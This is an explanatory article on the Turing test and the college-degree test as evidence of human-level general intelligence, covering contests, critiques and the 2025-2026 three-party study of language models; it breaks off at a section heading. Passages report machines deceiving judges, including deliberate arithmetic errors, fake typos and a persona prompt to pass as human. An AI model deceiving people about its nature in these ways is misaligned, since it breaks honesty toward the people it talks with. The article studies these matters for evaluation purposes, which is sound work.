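# College examinations and the Turing test as tests of human-level artificial general intelligence

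## What these tests are meant to show

A human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with intelligence about as broad and capable as a human's. Some researchers have suggested identifying one by what it can do in a human setting. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. In the college student test, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012, a machine enrols at a university, takes the classes and earns the degree. Both tests are competence-based, meaning that the examiner judges what the system can do and ignores its internal workings.

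The term AGI is much younger than the Turing test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and report that Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for one of Goertzel's books. It caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess.

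"As capable as a human being" doesn't specify which people or which tasks. Burnell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, would compare a machine with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Under OpenAI's charter, a system must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Andrew Ng, who proposed another test in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* at the start of 2026, wants AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and complains that businesses announce AGI by setting a much lower standard. A machine could meet the first of these three standards without meeting the others.

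### A criterion in place of a definition

Turing did not think that we had to define thinking before testing for it. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said, "I don't really see that we need to agree on a definition at all."

There is still no agreed definition of intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy, and then checks under different definitions the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on psychometric profile, efficiency at learning new skills, or graded levels of capability. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing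 workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so another reader might well reverse some of these verdicts. The disagreement between definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different quantities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to the same difference in definitions.

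An operational criterion is an observable outcome that researchers fix in advance, so that people with different theories of intelligence can at least agree on whether it occurred. *What is AGI?*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, offers four such criteria in answer to the common complaint that AGI is too ill-defined for anyone to say much about it. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) settled on a high-level goal for more practical reasons. They thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure was practically impossible to build because human abilities vary so much, both within one person and between people, and this goal was the best that their group of a dozen researchers could agree on.

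Such a goal marks only the arrival of human-level AGI. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, considers this relatively straightforward to test for and partial progress much harder to measure. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, offer a hypothesis to explain the difficulty, which they do not claim to have proved. If general intelligence needs, say, ten components working together, a system with eight of them may be badly impaired, and a system with six may do hardly anything. Meanwhile, a far simpler system built for one particular task can beat the half-finished general system at that task. If they are right, a machine that scores half marks while working toward a degree need not be halfway to AGI.

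The operational criterion moves the dispute from what "intelligence" means to how well a test's outcome supports the inference that the system is intelligent. Its drawback is that it depends entirely on the strength of that inference.

### Sufficient and necessary tests

Suppose a coach wants to know whether someone can run five kilometres. Finishing a marathon is a sufficient test, because anyone who can do it can also run five kilometres. Failing to finish doesn't disprove the ability, since many people who can run five kilometres can't run a marathon. Running a hundred metres is a necessary test, because anyone who can't do it can't run five kilometres either. Passing it is only weak evidence that someone can run the full distance.

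The proponents of the Turing test and the college student test offered a pass as sufficient to establish human-level general intelligence, not as a requirement for it. It is easy to think of generally intelligent systems that would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions intelligent creatures that do not share the human way of life, or that refuse to take part in games of pretence. Such cases count against the Turing test only if someone claims that it is necessary. To refute the claim that a test is sufficient, critics need an example of something that passes and is not intelligent.

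Few real tests are sufficient in the strict sense, so it helps to restate the terms as probabilities. Write P(pass | AGI) for the probability that a machine passes if it has human-level AGI, and P(pass | not AGI) for the probability that it passes if it does not. A test is sufficient, for practical purposes, when P(pass | not AGI) is near zero. It is not necessary when P(pass | AGI) is well below one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of AGI after a pass:

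P(AGI | pass) = P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) ÷ [P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(pass | not AGI) × P(not AGI)]

Suppose an observer thinks a machine has a 10% chance of being a human-level AGI, P(pass | AGI) is 0.6, and P(pass | not AGI) is 0.01. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for any real test. Among 1,000 such machines, 100 are AGIs, and 60 of those pass. Of the other 900, 9 pass. So 60 of the 69 machines that pass are AGIs, and a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 87%. A failure lowers it only to about 4%, because 40 of the 931 machines that fail are AGIs.

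If P(pass | not AGI) is 0.3 instead and nothing else changes, the same 60 machines with AGI pass, but so do 270 without it. A pass then raises the probability that a machine has AGI to about 18%.

The test's usefulness depends more on a machine's chance of passing without general intelligence than on P(pass | AGI). Halving P(pass | AGI) to 0.3 in the first case would still leave about a 77% probability that a machine that passes has general intelligence. But nobody can look up the chance of passing without it.

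A machine without general intelligence may pass a test by luck, and more testing can make this less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Turing's proposal as probabilistic, in that a machine that does well in many long sessions against skilled opponents has a far stronger claim to intelligence than one that gets through a single short session against beginners. A machine that passes three sessions in ten by luck will almost never pass ten in a row. But repetition helps only if luck in one session is independent of luck in the others. A method that gets a machine through one session without general intelligence will probably work in the next session too.

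### The assumption of a single route

Treating a pass as sufficient evidence of general intelligence assumes that there is no other way to pass. Similarly, finishing a marathon shows that someone can run only if they couldn't have taken a tram to the last kilometre. Race organisers know about trams and can watch for them, but researchers who propose a test for AGI have to rule out shortcuts that nobody has invented yet.

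Chess is the standard example of a test wrongly taken to show general intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, called chess the intellectual game par excellence in 1958. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, they wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." Their reasoning was sensible, because the only good chess players anyone had met were people, who used the same judgement, memory and planning elsewhere.

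A little later in the same paper, they acknowledged the gap in this argument. They allowed that there might be a trick, something that stood to human thought "as the wheel to the human leg", with quite different methods but supremely effective in its way and perhaps very simple. A wheel is faster than a leg on a road but useless on a staircase. A machine that relied on such a trick might play excellent chess without revealing anything about how people think.

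Chess proved to be a poor test of general intelligence. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but Adams and colleagues point out that it could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming by humans. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explained that chess programs capture some human abilities but rely on the limited branching of the tree of possible moves. A fast enough machine can search so much of that tree that it does not need a person's judgement about where to look.

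In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon had reason to put P(pass | not AGI) quite low for championship chess. For a machine built like Deep Blue, this probability was close to one. They had mainly misjudged how many ways there are to play chess well, which depends on what engineers later invent. Muehlhauser draws a similar lesson from driverless cars. A researcher in the 1960s might have taken a driverless car as proof of AGI, and would not have thought of Google's shortcut of mapping almost every road in high precision beforehand.

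Goertzel and Wigmore doubt that anyone can tell in advance which tests have a shortcut. They discuss several tests for partial progress, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house or answering questions about a story. For each one, some researchers think passing is impossible without most of an AGI, while others expect a narrow program to pass. Goertzel and Wigmore write that the only way to find out is for many people to try hard for a long time. Once a test becomes famous, many people do try hard, but they have an incentive to find the easiest way to pass, which may not be the general one.

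A defender of the Turing test or the college degree can answer that chess was an unusually bad choice. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, whereas a judge in conversation can ask about anything and a degree takes years of varied work. A trick that covered all of that would start to look like real intelligence. Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007), observes that most philosophers consider the Turing test hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet it would seem mere orneriness to deny intelligence to a machine that passed a full-fledged one. Breadth is a good reason to put P(pass | not AGI) lower for conversation than for chess, but how much lower depends on the machines that attempt the test.

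### What an exam score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the ability it is taken to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *Measuring what Matters*, with intelligence as their example. A model that does well on a test with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. With 29 expert reviewers, the researchers examined 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

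One difficulty with examinations written for people is that their writers could assume a great deal about the candidates. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it handles larger numbers, a limitation that hardly matters for human candidates.

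When a student passes a thermodynamics final, an employer infers that she can do much more than answer those dozen questions. He expects her to handle related problems, notice when an answer is absurd and learn the next subject in reasonable time. The exam tests almost none of this, but in people these abilities tend to come together. Mitchell objects to giving such exams to machines because this link may be missing, so a machine will not necessarily be able to do what a human with the same score could do. Goertzel made the same point in 2011 in the discussion under his essay with Wigmore. He wrote that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to be good at many useful things, while the programs of the day that solved analogies had no other useful abilities.

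Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the objection formally. They compare a human test given to a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to continue it) with a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Psychologists model the answer to a test item as

X = α + λξ + ε

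where ξ is the hidden trait, λ is how strongly the item reflects that trait, α is a baseline and ε is noise. They estimate α and λ from the answers of a particular population of people. Comparing the scores of two groups is legitimate only under measurement invariance: individuals with the same ξ must have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If that fails between humans and language models, the same score can reflect different amounts of the trait, or something else entirely. Researchers can test for invariance, but they need a representative sample of each group, and Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be.

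Sühr and colleagues also report an opposing view from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks have served machine learning well because the ranking of models on one dataset often holds on others. They accept this for models trained on the same data. But consistent rankings of models are little help in a sufficient test for AGI, which has to compare a machine with people and show that it has reached a threshold.

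An advocate of competence-based tests might reply that she cares only about what a machine can do, not about its hidden traits. That position is consistent, but it means that a pass shows only that the machine can do the tasks on the test. To call the machine generally intelligent, she has to predict its performance on other tasks, and she needs evidence from machines to do so, because evidence from people may not apply to them.

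A score can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, which directly raises P(pass | not AGI). Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith, because the training text is so large and popular questions circulate so widely. When researchers gave models new questions like those in GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models did markedly worse than on the originals.

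The usual remedy is to keep the questions private until the test, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. That is hard with a university degree, because syllabuses, textbooks and many past papers are public, and next year's exam tends to resemble last year's. In a Turing test, the judge makes up the questions on the spot.

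## Turing's imitation game and the objections to it

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a guessing game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. All three type so that voices don't reveal the answer. If asked about the length of his hair, the man might say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman can say that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

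Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. His criterion compares two error rates. If interrogators misidentify the players in 35 of every 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine meets the criterion if they also go wrong in about 35 of every 100 games against it. If men succeeded at the deception in only 10 of every 100 games, the machine would need to succeed in only about 10.

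Turing attached no time limit to this criterion and did not say who the interrogators should be. The second omission causes more trouble, because an interrogator who decided by tossing a coin would be wrong half the time in both games, and every machine would then meet the criterion.

He also left it unclear whom the machine should impersonate. Read literally, the machine pretends to be a woman, but later in the paper Turing restates the game with a man in the woman's place and assumes that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) distinguishes a gender test, in which the interrogator looks for the woman, from a species test, in which the interrogator looks for the human. Hayes and Ford consider the gender test cleverer because the interrogator would not suspect that one of the players might be a machine. Later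 contests have used the species test.

Because the players type their answers, the interrogator can raise almost any subject without testing physical abilities. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, giving 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not mention the error there, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

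### The prediction for the year 2000

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He presented this as a conjecture about how far engineers would get, and did not say that a machine which fooled interrogators 30% of the time would be thinking.

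A machine could fulfil the prediction without meeting the criterion, or the other way round. If men fool interrogators in 40% of five-minute games, a machine that fools them in 30% fulfils the prediction but does worse than the men. If men fool them in only 20%, a machine that matches the men meets the criterion but falls short of the predicted 30%.

People often confuse Turing's criterion with his prediction. Hayes and Ford write that Turing proposed conversations of, say, ten minutes and a machine that successfully takes the man's place 70% of the time, which matches neither his criterion nor his prediction.

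### Sufficient but not necessary

Turing himself recognized that a machine could fail the game unfairly. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that if someone nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection."

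This concedes that the game is not a necessary test, because the objection matters only when a machine fails.

It is less clear what Turing thought a pass would show. Blay Whitby, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, points out that Turing always wrote of a game, and that commentators renamed it a test and took it for an operational definition of intelligence. In his 1952 broadcast, Turing said that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but was close enough for the discussion. Whitby is probably right that Turing was not offering a definition, but Turing did argue that a pass would be very good evidence of thought, which doesn't require defining thought.

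### The viva voce

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. In practice, we don't apply that standard to one another.

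He then observed that people already play the imitation game without the second player, in the oral examination called a viva voce, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and a pleasant one, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

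Each question depends on the previous answer, so a candidate who had memorised an essay about the poem would soon be stuck. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such good and sustained answers as "an easy contrivance". Turing took that phrase to cover something like a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

This brings the game close to university examining. An examiner who suspects a student of reciting asks follow-up questions and judges the student's understanding from the replies alone. Turing asked that machines be judged the same way. The viva differs from the full game because it has no second player, so the examiner judges whether the answers are good instead of guessing who is human. A candidate that is plainly a machine could therefore pass.

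The examiner also relies on students' limited memory. A few good answers to unexpected questions rule out rote learning because no student could have memorised answers to everything the examiner might have asked, but a machine with a large enough memory might have done so.

### A machine with every reply in store

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first made Turing's position harder to attack by removing the judge, who might be prejudiced or gullible, and requiring only that the machine be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then argued that his machine would meet this requirement yet have "the intelligence of a toaster".

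In a test that lasts an hour, a typist can produce only so many different strings of sentences, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Suppose a very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps every conversation in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the collection on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues until the hour is up.

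The machine never works anything out. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are not evidence of his own intelligence.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build this machine. Block gives the figures himself. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives

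(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save a great deal of tape by storing the conversations as a tree, with a single reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's fifty remarks create new branches. That still leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰.

Block answers that the machine's size doesn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. This seems right against someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. But anyone who wants to test real machines needs only the weaker claim that no machine people could actually build would pass without being intelligent, and a machine too big for the universe doesn't refute that.

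Stuart Shieber's 2007 paper on the Turing test as an interactive proof defends the test by arguing that, given the physical limits on storage, a machine that keeps answering unpredictable questions sensibly cannot be reading all its answers from a table. Passing the test is therefore overwhelming statistical evidence, though not logical proof, that the machine has a more compact way of producing its answers.

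Block had considered a similar move, in which the defender adds to the definition of intelligence that the machine must avoid an explosive search through possibilities. He replied that this gives up the idea that only behaviour matters, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. That is true, but it doesn't undermine a practical test, because the defender can infer something about the machine's internal workings from its behaviour, just as an examiner does with a student.

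One weakness of the defence is that a compact method need not be intelligent. Block notes that people in a long Turing test would get bored, misread sentences, ramble and complain. A machine that only had to match them might pass with a fairly small store of replies and some conversational tricks. Unlike the full table, such a machine is easy to build.

### Judges and their weaknesses

The best-known program that converses by using tricks is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It looks for keywords and has stock responses for each. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It can also change "you" to "I" and return the user's sentence as a question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly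 to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its interrogators are.

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest established by the manufacturer Hugh Loebner, tested programs of this sort in public. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program of the day could pass as human in an open conversation, so they gave each program and each hidden human a single topic and told the judges to converse without "trickery or guile". They recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two humans, ranked all eight from least to most human, and drew a line between those they thought were machines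 and those they thought were people.

The ten judges made 60 decisions about programs and got 8 (13%) wrong. Five of those mistakes were about the winning program, which half the judges took for a person. Three judges also mistook a human, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. She was answering questions about Shakespeare, and at least one of the three reasoned that no human would know that much about him. The average rankings nevertheless put both humans above all the programs.

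Shieber thought the set-up might explain one or two of the judges' errors. The judges knew that at least two of the players were human, and equipment failures had left exactly two humans. A judge who mistook one of them for a machine therefore had to count a machine as human.

The winner's choice of topic explains more of the result. Joseph Weintraub, whose program won again the next year, had entered it under "whimsical conversation", so even replies that made no sense seemed to fit the topic. Shieber calls this strategy PARRY's finesse, after Kenneth Colby's program PARRY, which simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients any better than chance, because people with paranoia also give evasive and disconnected answers. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish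 and see whether the program repeated it later, but the rule against trickery forbade this.

A program called Eugene Goostman used the same tactic in June 2014, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a contest at the Royal Society in London, this time with no restrictions on topic. Thirty judges each talked for five minutes with a human and a machine in parallel, and Goostman convinced 33% of them that it was human. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) counted anything above 30% as a pass and announced that Goostman was the first program to achieve it. Vladimir Veselov, who helped develop the program, said in the same announcement that Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it perfectly reasonable that he didn't know everything.

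In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan objected that the organisers had turned Turing's prediction into a pass mark. He added that PARRY had fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972, so by this standard a machine had passed four decades earlier. Goostman also passed by only one judge, since it convinced 10 of 30 and would have missed the mark with 9, which is exactly 30%. With so few judges, its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah's later report on the event, counted an interrogator as fooled if they could not say for certain which player was the machine, which is a looser standard than picking the wrong one. The university's announcement gives no error rate for games between a man and a woman, so we cannot tell from it whether Goostman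 met Turing's actual criterion.

A better interrogator would have exposed the chatbot Eugene Goostman in a minute or two. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how many legs a camel has, and the program answers "Something between 2 and 4." It gives exactly the same answer about an ant. Shieber's *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) traces the program's methods to ELIZA and suggests that anyone with the slightest familiarity with chatbots could have unmasked it quickly.

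Defenders of the test can fairly blame the way people ran these contests. With knowledgeable interrogators, an hour or more of conversation and no ban on trick questions, neither Weintraub's program nor Goostman would have had any chance of passing. So neither contest refutes the claim that passing a strict test is sufficient. But if the result depends so much on the conditions, "passing the Turing test" means little unless we know who asked the questions and for how long. Hayes and Ford say that success would show either that the machine is intelligent or that the judge was not clever enough to ask sufficiently telling questions, which Turing's rules don't specify.

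### Questions that take a human life to answer

Very good interrogators can make the test too hard. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but argues that only something that had lived as people do could pass.

Robert French tells a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there give up on defining flight and adopt a Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull and a supposed flying machine on radar screens, and certify the machine only if they can never tell the two apart. The test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses. The philosophers can correctly say that they only promised a sufficient test for flight, but their test is for flying like a Nordic seagull.

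The conversational equivalent is what French calls a subcognitive question, one whose answer depends on the unconscious associations that people build up over their lives. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The day before the test, an interrogator could time volunteers on a list of such pairs, then give both players the same list and pick as human the one whose times were closer to the volunteers' averages. French's other examples are more like ordinary conversation. They ask how good "Flugly" would be as the surname of a glamorous film star or as a child's name for a teddy bear, and how people would rate dry leaves as hiding places or jackets as blankets. Most people have an opinion at once, although nobody taught them the answers.

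French thinks it is impossible to ban such questions as unfair, because everything worth asking about, including analogies, jokes and poetry, depends on the same associations. So does the exchange about summer and winter days in Turing's example of a viva. Answers also depend on the body. A creature just like us but with its eyes on its knees would experience bicycles, crowded corridors and long trousers differently, and a patient interrogator could eventually detect this from its typed answers.

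The best reply came from an experiment. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to answer French's questions with a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. For the teddy bear, he took the pages that mentioned both "bear" and "teddy" and counted how many had a word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". There were 421 such pages out of 508,833. The same method gave 4 out of 21,682 for an accountant in a film and 1 out of 12,216 for a glamorous actress. He then converted each proportion p to French's ten-point scale:

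rating = 1 + 9 × (p − lowest p) ÷ (highest p − lowest p)

The rounded scores were 1 for the actress, 2 for the accountant and 10 for the teddy bear. French had ranked them in the same order, though he thought it was a good name for the accountant. Turney reports that French seemed to agree that the answers were human-like.

This is a small demonstration. The actress's score rests on a single web page, and Turney himself turned each question into a search query, assuming that the machine could already do this step. But he fixed his method before running any searches and allowed himself one try per question. He found that people leave traces of their associations in what they write, and that a program can pick these up without having had the experiences behind them.

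French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, partly accepted this. He thought that machines with enough data might well answer questions about people's reactions and feelings that had been hopeless a decade earlier, but that questions about the body would still expose them. For example, if you put your palms together, fold down your two middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and try to part the other pairs of fingers one at a time, your ring fingers won't separate. He admitted that someone may have described this online, but said there are thousands of similar quirks. He was convinced that no machine would pass the test in the foreseeable future. Large language models have since cast doubt on that forecast, at least in short games.

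If French is right, a machine with general intelligence but no human past has little chance of passing. The test could still be sufficient if machines without general intelligence passed even more rarely. The result in Turney's reply to French gives reason to doubt that they would, because his program was extremely narrow. If a machine built purely to imitate people had a 5% chance of passing, and a generally intelligent machine that had never lived as a human had a 1% chance, a pass would be evidence against general intelligence.

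### Imitation as a goal

Hayes and Ford wanted AI researchers to drop the Turing test altogether, partly because of its experimental design. Psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, because one experimenter may miss a difference that another would find by looking harder. The imitation game is such an experiment, since a machine passes when the interrogator finds no difference.

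Statistics can answer some of this. If interrogators picked the right player in 500 of 1,000 games, their true success rate would probably lie between about 47% and 53%, so any difference they could detect would be very small. That limit applies only to those interrogators and the questions they thought of, and people will think of new questions as they learn how machines talk. Hayes and Ford report that judges at the Loebner contest recognized many programs as machines at the first hint of ELIZA, whose conversation had seemed quite human to some people when it was new.

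They also complain that the game cannot measure partial progress. A man who seemed feminine in nine-tenths of what he said would still almost always lose. One could record how often a machine fools people, but that number might rise for the wrong reasons. Shieber imagines a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, awarded every year for the highest flight. Someone wins the first round with springs on his shoes. After that everyone works on bigger springs, and the research that will one day lead to an aircraft wins nothing.

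Hayes and Ford's deepest objection is that the game requires deception. To win, a machine has to hide any ability that people lack and keep track of the impression it is making. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. They conclude that researchers trying to win the game must build "an artificial con artist". Early designers of flying machines also relied on imitation, copying beaks and feathers because they did not yet know which parts of a bird mattered. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on lift and control, and the aircraft they built would fail any test of resemblance to a bird.

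This argument is convincing as advice about what to build, but it is weaker as an objection to the game as a sufficient test, because an engineer can agree that aeroplanes should not be built to imitate birds and still accept that anything that moves exactly like a seagull on radar is flying.

The complaint about deception does not apply to the viva, because the candidate has no need to pretend. French reaches a similar position. He imagines a computer that says openly what it is, asks not to be questioned about falling off a bicycle, and offers to discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis. It would lose the imitation game at once, but an examiner could still find out whether it understood the poetry.

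## The three-party Turing tests of 2025 and 2026

The organisers of the first Loebner contest restricted the topics of conversation, but researchers testing large language models no longer have to, because these models can talk about almost anything. Several early tests of the models used a two-player game, in which an interrogator chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person. The interrogator has nobody to compare the partner with, and may judge wrongly by assuming that most partners are human. Turing's three-party game avoids both problems.

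The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen returned to the three-party game for these reasons in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They released their first results as a preprint in March 2025 and published the full paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They concluded that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

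### A split screen and five minutes

The interrogator questioned a human and a machine, called the witnesses, in two chat windows on one screen. The interrogator wrote first, and each player could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that they didn't arrive implausibly fast. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to pick the witness they thought was human and give a reason.

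Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. This produced 1,023 usable games. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted about four minutes.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. The shorter one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules, some recent news and a few things that the human players would know, such as how much the study paid. The longer one, a persona prompt, also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and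 uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models in a separate exploratory study.

A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. If interrogators guessed at random, every machine's win rate would be about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
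| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because students could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat. Even so, most of the students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student.

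### How much the win rates prove

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games. Guessing interrogators would have given it about 127 wins, with a standard deviation of

√(254 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8.0

The actual result is 58 wins higher, or about 7.3 standard deviations. Luck would produce a result this high less than once in a trillion such experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 67% to 78%. Under the design, no interrogator met this machine more than once, so a few very gullible people can't account for the result.

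LLaMa's 56% is harder to interpret because it averages win rates of 65% among Prolific workers and 45% among students, a gap that luck would rarely produce. It makes more sense to say that LLaMa beat the human witnesses in the first group and roughly matched them in the second than to treat 56% as a property of the model.

A win rate close to 50% is also weak evidence on its own, because it could occur if the machine talks just like a person or if bored interrogators clicked at random. Hayes and Ford raised this objection to experiments designed to find no difference, and Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to address it. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, so most of them were paying attention and had enough time to spot a weak machine.

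But ELIZA is very easy to spot, so interrogators who can identify it might still miss a subtler difference that others would notice. Some of ELIZA's 31 wins also came from interrogators who thought it was too unpleasant to be an AI. One chose it as the human because "they were sarcastic".

Bored interrogators can't explain GPT-4.5's result, since guessing would have pulled its win rate down toward 50%. But a machine that people pick as the human 73% of the time is not strictly indistinguishable from a person, because an interrogator who reversed their usual verdict would have been right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people probably differ in how human they seem to strangers, so one of two human witnesses might regularly beat the other. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

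### Fifteen minutes instead of five

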